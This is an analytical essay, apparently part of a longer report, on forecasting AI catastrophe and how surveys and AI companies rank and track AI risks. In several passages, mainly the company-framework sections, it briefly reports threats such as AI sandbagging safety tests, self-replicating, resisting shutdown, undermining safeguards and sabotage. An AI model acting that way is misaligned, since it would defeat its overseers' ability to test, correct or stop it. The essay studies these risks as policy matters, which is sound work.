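If a company follows whatever an expert advises and pays the expert by Brier score, the expert can do best by recommending a plan that is certain to cause an accident. For example, plan A might leave a 10% chance of a serious accident, while plan B makes one certain. Recommending A with an honest forecast of 10% brings an expected penalty of 0.09, while recommending B with a forecast of 100% brings no penalty.

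A decision scoring rule is a formula for paying an expert who both recommends an action and forecasts its result. One way to keep the forecasts honest is to choose the action at random, giving every option some chance, and to weight the score more heavily when an unlikely option is chosen. But the decision-maker must then sometimes take an action that the forecasts rate as worse, according to *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023). No company should release a dangerous AI system even one time in a hundred to keep its forecasters honest. The paper instead proposes that experts forecast something that can be observed for every option, whichever one the decision-maker picks. For example, an AI company could test each plan it is considering against simulated attacks and score the forecasts on the results.

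In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out which payments encourage an expert to make honest recommendations when the decision-maker always follows them. These payments all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. If the decision-maker offers shares at rising prices, the expert buys until the price exceeds what they expect a share to pay, which reveals the plan's expected value. Experts must not be able to bet against the project, because they could then profit from its failure.

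Shares suit forecasts of extinction in one respect, because they should be worthless if everyone dies, and they would be. But Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no such rule can strictly reward honesty about any part of the outcome forecast except the plan's expected value. An expert who sees a 1% chance of losing everything would buy as many shares as one who is certain of losing 1%, so a planner can't infer the probability of extinction from their purchases.

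Experts may also care about the decision itself, as an engineer would if their bonus depended on a product launch. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for this case. Earlier work on decision markets had assumed that experts had no stake in the decision.

### Short-run questions and the persuasion tournament

A third substitute is to ask questions that can be settled within a few years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend a set of early-warning questions that each correlate strongly with the distant outcome and weakly with one another. Accuracy on these could show whose long-run forecasts to trust, though they concede that nobody knows how fast the link between short-run and long-run accuracy weakens. They also want policymakers to receive unbiased forecasts first and only then account for the stakes.

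The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran in 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular risks, who tried to persuade each other as well as to forecast. Their median probabilities for AI were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
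| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

If loss of control is as severe as the running example assumes, using a probability of 3% instead of 0.38% would raise expected harm from $3,800 billion to $30,000 billion, so it matters which group is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. One of these results was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%.

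The experts were further off on clean energy, and across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that extended past trends. Accuracy barely correlated with beliefs about extinction, so these results can't settle whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth. The four AI benchmarks slightly favor the experts, but they all depend on how fast AI improves, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Faster progress also doesn't establish that AI will kill anyone.

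The institute's newer panel surveys experts and superforecasters repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 on AI's abilities and impact, without a probability of catastrophe:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists (median probability) | 80% | 80% |
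| Median year, if that happens | 2050 | 2047 |
| By 2040, AI matters as much as agriculture did | 24% | 23% |
| By 2040, AI matters as much as the rise of humans did | 11% | 8.5% |

AGI here means AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The groups' answers are close, but a change that large could be good or bad, so the 11% is not a risk estimate.

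The AGI question also resolves by the panelists' opinion, and such questions are easy to misread. If a survey asks what share of panelists will eventually judge AI progress to have been rapid, an answer of 30% could mean a 30% chance that they all will, or near-certainty that about 30% of them will. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after readers objected to an error of this kind, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

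### How much a warning sign would reveal

The answers to many short-run questions about AI reveal little about the risk of catastrophe. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. Popular topics such as AI's near-term economic effects did not seem to be strong candidates.

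In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a method for finding better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who gave a probability of extinction by AI and then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that probability a lot. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a new probability of extinction on each branch. The team turned the events into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if that event happened.

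These estimates give each question a value of information (VOI), the average improvement in the log score that a forecaster expects from learning the answer:

**VOI = P(sign) × D(yes) + (1 − P(sign)) × D(no)**

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the extra log penalty for keeping the old probability when the new one is right. McCaslin and colleagues divide the VOI by its maximum, which is the value of learning whether the catastrophe will happen.

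Take a catastrophe with a probability of 2% and two possible signs of it:

| Sign | Chance of appearing | Catastrophe if it appears | Catastrophe if it doesn't | VOI | Share of maximum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 10% | 11% | 1% | 0.0130 | 13% |
| Y | 50% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.0001 | 0.1% |

For X, D(yes) = 0.11 × ln(0.11/0.02) + 0.89 × ln(0.89/0.98) = 0.102, and D(no) = 0.0031. The VOI is 0.1 × 0.102 + 0.9 × 0.0031 = 0.0130. X is a fifth as likely as Y and about 127 times as informative. Both signs are consistent with today's 2%, since 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% and 0.5 × 2.2% + 0.5 × 1.8% both equal 2%.

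A team that ranked these questions by likelihood would put Y first, and if it kept only signs with at least a 20% chance, it would discard X. After watching Y for years, its estimate would be either 1.8% or 2.2%. If an emergency program were justified only when the estimate exceeded 5%, neither result would affect the decision to start one. Watching X would change that decision one time in ten.

The formula also counts how likely a sign is to appear, so a dramatic sign can still score low. A sign with a 0.1% chance of appearing that raised the probability of catastrophe to 50% would score 1.3% of the maximum, well above Y's score but only a tenth of X's.

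The superforecasters' answers show the same pattern. These are five of the 15 questions that they assessed in detail:

| Sign | Average chance | Average multiple of extinction risk if it appears | Average share of maximum VOI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 6% | 23 | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 16% | 13 | 3.55% |
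| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% |
| By 2030, an AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test | 43% | 1.1 | 0.27% |
| By 2040, AI matches human intelligence | 53% | 1.0 | 0.14% |

Ranking these five by likelihood gives the exact reverse of ranking them by information. If the team had applied its 10% minimum to the superforecasters' estimates, it would have dropped the most informative question.

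The scores are fragile because each of the top two depends heavily on one person's answers, and none of the differences between questions in the superforecasters' ratings was statistically significant. One superforecaster gave the second sign a 0.5% chance of appearing but said it would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The sign about power-seeking had a lower average score but was the most robust when McCaslin and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers.

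How informative a question is also depends on what a person already believes. The question about human-level AI scored 4.19% among the four concerned experts who answered it, 30 times its score among superforecasters. The general finding has somewhat better support, because interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting sites, a statistically significant difference.

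Value of information (VOI) also doesn't measure how much time a warning sign leaves for action. The highest-scoring sign would appear only after AI had killed a million people. A planner might prefer to monitor for the shutdown of a power-seeking system, which could happen while the harm was still small.

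## One survey of 24 AI risks ranked in several ways

Readers need to see the separate judgements behind a ranking to tell how another formula would have changed it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) includes enough of those judgements to allow a comparison. It reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. The top five risks differ depending on whether the answers are sorted by average severity, probability of catastrophe, overall concern or the effect of precautions.

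### How the experts answered

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 participants finished all three. The 24 risks come from a catalog that condenses 1,725 entries from 74 earlier frameworks. They range from unfair discrimination to AI misalignment, in which AI systems act against the goals or values of the people who build or use them.

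For each risk, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by late 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, democracy and privacy. These are the levels for two of them:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million |
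| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

If a risk could do several kinds of harm, participants used the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the survey with the University of Queensland.

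Participants did this twice, once for a "business as usual" case that assumed no new precautions against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" case that assumed governments and organizations made cost-effective efforts to reduce them. People rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. All participants could also name up to three risks that concerned them most.

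They also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable, and developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern AI as the most responsible. The responsibility rating is itself a composite of who should act, who is able to act and who helps cause the harm. A government that could easily prevent a harm and a company that causes it might get the same rating for different reasons.

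Under business as usual, participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

These figures can't simply be combined into a probability that some AI catastrophe will happen, because the categories overlap. An AI-assisted bioweapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" (what AI systems are able to do) and "weapons and cyberattacks" (what people use them for). If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the surveyed risks overlapped completely, the chance of any catastrophe would be no higher than that of the most likely one, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

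### The top fives side by side

The table shows the top five risks by each measure. The last column uses the same answers to rank what remains after mitigation.

| Place | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | Share naming it a top concern | Fall in catastrophic chance with mitigations (points) | Catastrophic chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Dangerous capabilities (21.5%) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) | Competitive dynamics (10) | Dangerous capabilities (12%) |
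| 2 | Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) | Power centralization (23.5%) | Dangerous capabilities (10) | Weapons and cyberattacks (12%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Power centralization (18.0%) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) | Weapons and cyberattacks (9) | Environmental harm (12%) |
| 4 | Power centralization (3.47) | AI misalignment (about 17%) | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) | AI misalignment (8) | Inequality and unemployment (11%) |
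| 5 | False information (3.44) | Environmental harm (17%) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) | Power centralization (7) | Power centralization (11%) |

The paper prints exact values for only some risks and charts the rest, so some places in the table are provisional. These are fourth and fifth place for catastrophic harm and fifth place for the fall, where the table shows the highest printed values. The 17% for environmental harm comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, whose probabilities match the paper's wherever both give them, although its list of top concerns differs.

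Dangerous capabilities, power centralization, and weapons and cyberattacks appear in all five columns. A planner who wanted only the three or so most serious risks would therefore get much the same answer from most of these measures. The columns differ mainly in which risks fill the other places.

AI misalignment is the clearest example of a catastrophic risk that a ranking by average severity can miss. Participants gave it about the same chance of catastrophe as competitive dynamics, the race between companies or countries to build AI quickly. Yet competitive dynamics ties for first place on average severity, while misalignment is outside the top five. Some participants thought misalignment was implausible with current kinds of AI, and others thought it was unlikely but very dangerous if it happened. Averaging gives the milder outcomes enough weight to obscure the chance of catastrophe.

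False information ranks fifth on average severity, but at least seven risks have a higher chance of being catastrophic, including governance failure at 14%.

The ranking by concern differs most from the others. Its top five includes disinformation and influence, which covers deliberate campaigns and surveillance, and loss of consensus reality, which means that people no longer share a basic picture of the facts. Neither makes the top five on any other measure in the table. Overreliance on AI ranks eighth on concern but twentieth on average severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may notice risks outside their own field more, or care about harms that the severity scale misses. Participants also had to decide for themselves how to weigh probability, severity and anything else, so each may have weighed them differently.

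Readers can easily confuse these lists. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the five risks with the highest average severity as the most severe. The initiative's dashboard, *AI Priority Risk View*, sorts risks by the chance of catastrophe unless the user chooses another measure. The Axios headline *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) could fit either list, or the list of what remains after mitigation.

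### What average severity hides

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the average with an example in which participants give a risk 20 points for negligible harm, 30 for minor, 30 for substantial, 15 for severe and 5 for catastrophic. Multiplying each level's number, from 1 to 5, by its probability and adding the results gives an average severity of 2.55. The probability of substantial harm or worse is 30 + 15 + 5, or 50%.

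This average treats the levels as equal steps, although they are ordinal. Moving one percentage point from severe to catastrophic raises the average by 0.01, as much as moving one from negligible to minor. The first change could mean hundreds of billions of dollars and the second a few thousand.

The gap between the two risks is much larger when severity levels are roughly converted into dollars. If a typical loss is $10 million at the substantial level, $1 billion at the severe level and $1 trillion at the catastrophic level, dangerous capabilities have an expected harm of about $215 billion and false information about $128 billion. The levels below catastrophic together add less than $1 billion to either figure. The expected harm from dangerous capabilities is 68% higher, while the two average severities, 3.49 and 3.44, differ by less than 2%. If catastrophes are about equally bad for every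 risk, ranking by the chance of catastrophe is almost the same as ranking by expected harm.

The paper's table of the five most severe risks doesn't include the probability of substantial harm or worse, but the averages put a lower limit on it. Average severity equals 1 plus the probabilities of reaching at least levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. For dangerous capabilities, average severity is 3.49 and the probability of reaching level 5 is 0.215, so the other three probabilities add up to 3.49 − 1 − 0.215, or 2.275. The probability of reaching level 2 can't exceed 1, so the probabilities for levels 3 and 4 add up to at least 1.275. Reaching level 3, substantial harm, is at least as likely as reaching level 4, so its probability is at least half of 1.275, or about 64%.

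The same calculation gives minimums of 64 to 66% for all five risks, and any of them could be as high as 100%. That isn't enough to put them in order. But the averages do reveal how bad participants expected each risk to be if it stopped short of catastrophe:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm | Average severity of all other outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 3.08 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 3.09 |
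| Power centralization | 18.0% | 3.13 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 3.19 |
| False information | 12.8% | 3.21 |

The two columns rank the five risks in opposite orders. The gaps in the last column are small, but they suggest that ranking by substantial harm or worse would move false information and competitive dynamics up the list. A measure that counts a $2 million loss the same as human extinction will tend to rank common harms above rare catastrophes.

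### Multiplying by the effect of mitigation

A planner also wants to know how much of each risk precautions would remove. The relative reduction is the fall in catastrophic probability divided by the original probability. Multiplying that by the original probability simply gives back the fall:

**P × (P − P with mitigations) ÷ P = P − P with mitigations**

The blended ranking is therefore the same as the ranking by fall. For the seven risks with printed figures in both cases, it looks like this:

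| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | Relative reduction | Blended score (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% | 10 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% | 9 |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 47% | 8 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% | 7 |
| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% | 6 |
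| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% | 5 |

Blending changes only one of the top five risks, replacing environmental harm with competitive dynamics. Participants cut the probability of four of the seven risks by nearly the same share, 43 to 47%. If they had cut every probability by the same share, the blended ranking would have matched the ranking by catastrophic probability.

Participants put the chance of catastrophe at about 17% for both environmental harm and misalignment, but they expected mitigation to lower it by 5 points for environmental harm and 8 for misalignment. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard, as advising organizations to put effort into risks in proportion to their expected harm. If both kinds of catastrophe were equally bad, that rule would give the two risks equal effort, even though participants expected mitigation to do more against misalignment.

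The fall is a rough measure of tractability at best, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask what any precaution would cost or how well it would work. They described the mitigations in one sentence, so participants may have pictured different policies. Someone who imagined a treaty to slow the AI race would expect a larger fall for competitive dynamics than someone who imagined voluntary safety pledges. Larger risks also have more room to fall, and precautions may already be under way for some of them, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

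### Extinction and a $100 billion loss in one band

The top band has no upper end, which is the most serious limitation of the ranking by catastrophic probability. A million deaths, human extinction and a financial loss of $100 billion all count as level 5.

Three scenarios from the running example belong in this band. The grid cyberattack would have a 20% chance of catastrophic harm, the AI-assisted pandemic 2% and loss of control 1%. Ranking them by expected harm reverses this order. Mass AI fraud, with a harm of $50 billion, would fit no level, because the severe level stops at $10 billion and the catastrophic level starts at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because participants in pilot tests thought it was too low.

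The thresholds for the top band aren't equivalent either. At the $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley used, a million deaths amount to $7 trillion, 70 times the financial threshold. A risk that mainly causes financial losses can therefore qualify as catastrophic much more easily than one that mainly causes deaths. Saeri and colleagues also note that permanent authoritarian rule, another level 5 outcome, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

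These differences in severity could easily outweigh the differences in the blended scores. AI misalignment scores 8 points and competitive dynamics 10, so misalignment would match it if its catastrophes were on average 25% worse. Severity could range from $100 billion to the end of humanity, a difference of many thousandfold. The survey contains no estimate of how bad each kind of catastrophe would be on average, so a planner who cares most about extinction would have to find one elsewhere before using any of these rankings.

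### Who took part and how high the probabilities are

The researchers recruited participants through invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves, so the participants were not a random sample of AI experts. Of 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 took part. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked at a leading AI company. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may worry about those risks more than their colleagues do. Each participant also rated the risks in their own specialty, where their concern may be greatest.

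Small differences in rank also mean little. The 95% confidence intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics (12.0% to 21.6%) overlap, and a different group of experts could have reversed the two. The intervals cover only the variation between participants, so they don't account for any bias the participants shared.

The probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave figures of 0.01 to 0.35% for AI catastrophes by 2030, at least 60 times lower than the survey's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. Much of that gap could come from how catastrophe was defined, since the tournament threshold was 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude," which still allows a tenfold error.

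An error of that size would leave the order unchanged if it affected every risk equally, but it would undermine arguments that depend on the absolute level. Saeri and colleagues argue that regulators in other fields, such as dam safety, would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That argument holds only if the 10% is roughly right and the catastrophes are comparable. They treat 10% as a reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks above or below it.

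It is also unclear how much of the harm participants attributed to AI. Slattery (2026), a co-author, announced the study in the forum post *Prioritizing Risks from AI*. In a comment on the post, Vasco Grilo asked whether the answers would have been much different if they had covered every source of each risk, not just AI. If not, participants might merely have associated AI with dangers that already existed. During the survey, one participant asked whether to rate the total harm or only the difference from a world without AI.

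The choice could change the ranking as well as the level. Suppose 10 of the 17 points for environmental harm reflect damage that would happen without AI. AI would then contribute 7 points. Misalignment would keep all 17 of its points, because only an AI system can cause it.

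## Which threats AI companies and governments choose to track

The experts in that survey rated a ready-made list of 24 risks. AI companies and governments draw up their own lists, and a threat left off usually gets fewer tests and no agreed limit, however dangerous it is. Many of these companies and governments choose threats by criteria such as whether the harm would be severe or whether anyone can measure how close an AI system is to causing it. Together, such criteria act as a composite score with only two values, on the list or off it.

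### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets out the company's policy on AI abilities that could cause severe harm. OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026. A threat that passes five tests can become a "tracked category." OpenAI then defines two levels of ability, High and Critical, and checks its models against them. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

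| Test | What must be true | Judgement behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how the most advanced AI would lead to severe harm | Probability, but only that it isn't zero |
| Measurable | Tests of a model's abilities can closely track the potential for the harm | Usefulness |
| Severe | The harm could be thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Severity |
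| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 and no advanced AI | Probability, counting only what AI adds |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it | Severity and usefulness |

The last column is an interpretation, since OpenAI doesn't label its tests this way. A threat has to pass all five tests, so failing one rules it out regardless of how it does on the others. In the formula for expected marginal benefit, by contrast, a huge severity can make up for low tractability, which is why loss of control comes first in the running example.

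Mass AI fraud and biased hiring software would fail the severity test, at $50 billion and $5 billion. The grid attack and the pandemic would probably pass all five tests. Loss of control would be only partly included, because OpenAI tracks one route to it, AI that speeds up its own improvement, but keeps others, such as AI that copies itself and resists shutdown, off the main list. The list would therefore contain two scenarios with a combined expected harm of $500 billion and only part of a third with an expected harm of $10,000 billion.

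The rest of loss of control is left off the list for reasons other than low probability. The plausibility test sets no minimum probability, so a catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance would pass as easily as one with a 10% chance, provided someone could describe how it would happen. The severity test doesn't exclude rare catastrophes either. It requires only one plausible route to severe harm, so milder outcomes don't count against a threat, whereas in the expert survey they lowered the average severity of misalignment. As a result, readers can infer almost nothing about how likely a threat is from its inclusion on the list.

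Whether a threat passes the "net new" test depends on how it is worded. "Someone releases an engineered virus" might fail, because a well-equipped laboratory could have done that in 2021. "Someone with basic training releases an engineered virus" would pass. OpenAI's High level for biology is worded in the narrower way, covering help that lets novices create known biological or chemical threats. An advantage of comparing with 2021 is that a threat can't drop off the list merely because a rival's AI already makes it possible.

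### Threats that are hard to measure

OpenAI requires measurability because crossing a measurable threshold triggers the framework's safeguards. A company that promised to act "once AI becomes deceptive," without a test for deception, could always say that this hadn't happened yet.

Threats without good tests can become "research categories" instead of tracked ones. OpenAI had five in 2025: working alone over long periods, underperforming on purpose in safety tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It promised to study them, work on better tests and publish summaries where feasible. Some are research categories because they wouldn't do direct harm but could weaken the defenses against tracked threats.

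Several of the planned responses still depend on the main list of tracked categories. OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model can carry out a long attack without human direction and has also reached High or Critical in a tracked category. A very autonomous model that stayed below High in biology, hacking and self-improvement would not trigger the report, though such a model may be rare, since the skills that make a model autonomous also help in those three areas.

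OpenAI's 2025 decision to move nuclear weapons from its tracked list to its research list combined several judgements. OpenAI pointed out that a bomb requires fissile material and specialized equipment, which is a reason to think the threat improbable. It also noted that nobody can fully study the threat without access to classified information, which makes it hard to measure. It judged nuclear risks likely to be much more severe than radiological ones, so it prioritized them in its research. A reader who sees only the move between lists can't tell how much of it was due to low probability and how much to secrecy.

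How hard a threat is to measure tells us little about its size, and the difficulty can be a reason to spend more on research. Suppose a threat has an expected harm of $10 trillion and no working test. A $1 billion research program has a 10% chance of producing a test, which would let safeguards remove 1% of the risk. The program is worth 0.1 × 0.01 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion, ten times its cost. By this reasoning, OpenAI's research categories make sense as long as they get substantial funding.

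Once a threat is on the list, OpenAI treats uncertainty in the opposite way. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written for regulators, the company reports that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. So if OpenAI can't tell whether a model has reached a dangerous level of hacking, it may assume that it has, whereas it keeps a different threat off the main list if it can't yet build a good test for it.

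A place on the main list has practical consequences. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a hold on the largest planned run, partly in response to a security incident involving the company Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

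Some of these precautions also help against threats on the second list. Monitors that look for unauthorized access and attempts to defeat safeguards would catch some AI systems trying to escape, whether or not anyone had a test for that ability. OpenAI said it now needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any major training run of a certain kind continues, ideally in the form of a safety case, a comprehensive argument about the risks, backed by evidence. This could reduce the bias toward measurable threats, because the company would have to defend its reasoning about the others instead of leaving them out.

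### Persuasion on two lists

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, meaning AI that could change people's beliefs on a dangerous scale. The 2025 version removed it. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. The company kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations.

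Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI's stated reasons concern severity and who can best deal with the problem, and either could justify the decision even if manipulation were certain. OpenAI gave no probability before or after the change, so the change should not be read as a forecast that AI manipulation had become less likely.

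A year later, the same threat appeared on another OpenAI list, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to comply with California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of control and "harmful manipulation." OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company now has two lists with different criteria for inclusion.

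The second list has a much lower threshold for severity. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, while the first list requires thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Because the second list's threshold applies to single incidents, it would include one $2 billion hack but could leave out the AI fraud in the running example, which does $50 billion of harm through many small thefts.

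OpenAI says it estimates severity and probability for three of the four categories on the second list and is still developing a method for the fourth, manipulation. It has defined three levels of ability for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, because it thinks watching for misuse after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, since an influence campaign depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do, but it leaves manipulation on the list without a threshold that would trigger any action.

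Manipulation came back because of the EU code, published in July 2025. The code lists the same four risks and requires companies that sign it to assess all of them, along with any other large-scale risks they identify for their own models. For each risk, the company must estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. A company therefore can't leave out a listed risk because it is hard to test, but it can still miss a threat that neither it nor the regulators identified.

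Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follows a third approach. In the September 2025 version, the company identifies foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need. Its list includes weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. Its approach to AI systems that might undermine human control is more exploratory. The framework gives no numerical probabilities, so readers can't use the list to calculate expected harm.

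### Anthropic's reasons and its ratings

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sets a higher bar for severity. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) focuses on the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Version 3.4, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December, covers known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that act against human interests in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research.

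The last of these could apply to energy, robotics or weapons research, but for now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It gives three reasons: AI systems are probably already strongest there, the ability is "more tractable to assess" than others, and faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner. These correspond roughly to probability, measurability and severity. Because Anthropic states them separately, a reader can reject one and keep the others. Someone who fears AI-driven weapons research, for example, can see that Anthropic postponed those tests partly because that ability is harder to assess.

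Anthropic also requires its regular risk reports to explain how it chose the threats. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on sabotage by AI systems, with separate headings for the size of the impact, its likelihood and the reasons for giving it priority. Anthropic focuses on sabotage that could raise the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to 3%. Because that increase is large relative to the original risk, Anthropic considers the stakes nearly as high as those of the catastrophe itself.

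Anthropic gives sabotage priority partly because it expects work on this threat now to provide early experience with problems that later threats will pose. This is a sensible judgement about usefulness, unrelated to the size of the risk.

The overall ratings don't show the separate judgements behind them. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible," from automated research "very low," and from new weapons "low," with substantial uncertainty. Readers can't multiply these phrases or compare them with another company's. The experiment on the phrase "very likely" showed that people can interpret the same words as very different numbers.

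By August 2026, Anthropic had raised the misalignment rating to "low," as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes. According to blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's individual claims pointed to "very low," but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. The rating therefore combines an estimate of the risk with a measure of confidence in that estimate, so a planner who compares the two editions could mistake Anthropic's increased uncertainty for an increase in risk.

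The definition of the threat had also changed. In February, it included AI systems that make innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August version leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code, according to thezvi, who considers this a serious omission because an AI system can do great damage in pursuit of some other goal. All else equal, a narrower threat should have a lower probability, so the two ratings are hard to compare even if "low" and "very low" have fixed meanings.

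The August report does break down the risk from misalignment in a useful way:

**Risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unmitigated**

This is close to calculating how much of a risk remains after a budget has removed part of it. But the contents list of the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company fills in the terms with phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated." If "very unlikely" meant a probability of 1 to 5%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" meant that 30 to 50% of the harm would remain, multiplying the two would give 0.3 to 2.5% of the full harm. A company that isn't sure of its numbers could publish ranges like these.

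Ratings that count safeguards also depend on the safeguards being switched on. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on a large set of contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic published its February rating during that period and listed real-time filters among its protections. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the effect on the overall risk may have been slight. A separate figure for the risk without filters would have helped outsiders judge the effect.

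Hacking is one of the three threats OpenAI tracks, but it is not on Anthropic's list of main threats. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, though he acknowledges the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough. The two companies could agree on how likely a major cyberattack is and still disagree about whether to list it, because OpenAI's threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars in damage and Anthropic's is global destabilization. Anthropic says it deals with less extreme harms through other policies. Mowshowitz worries that any short list will lead people to treat the chosen examples as the only threats that matter.

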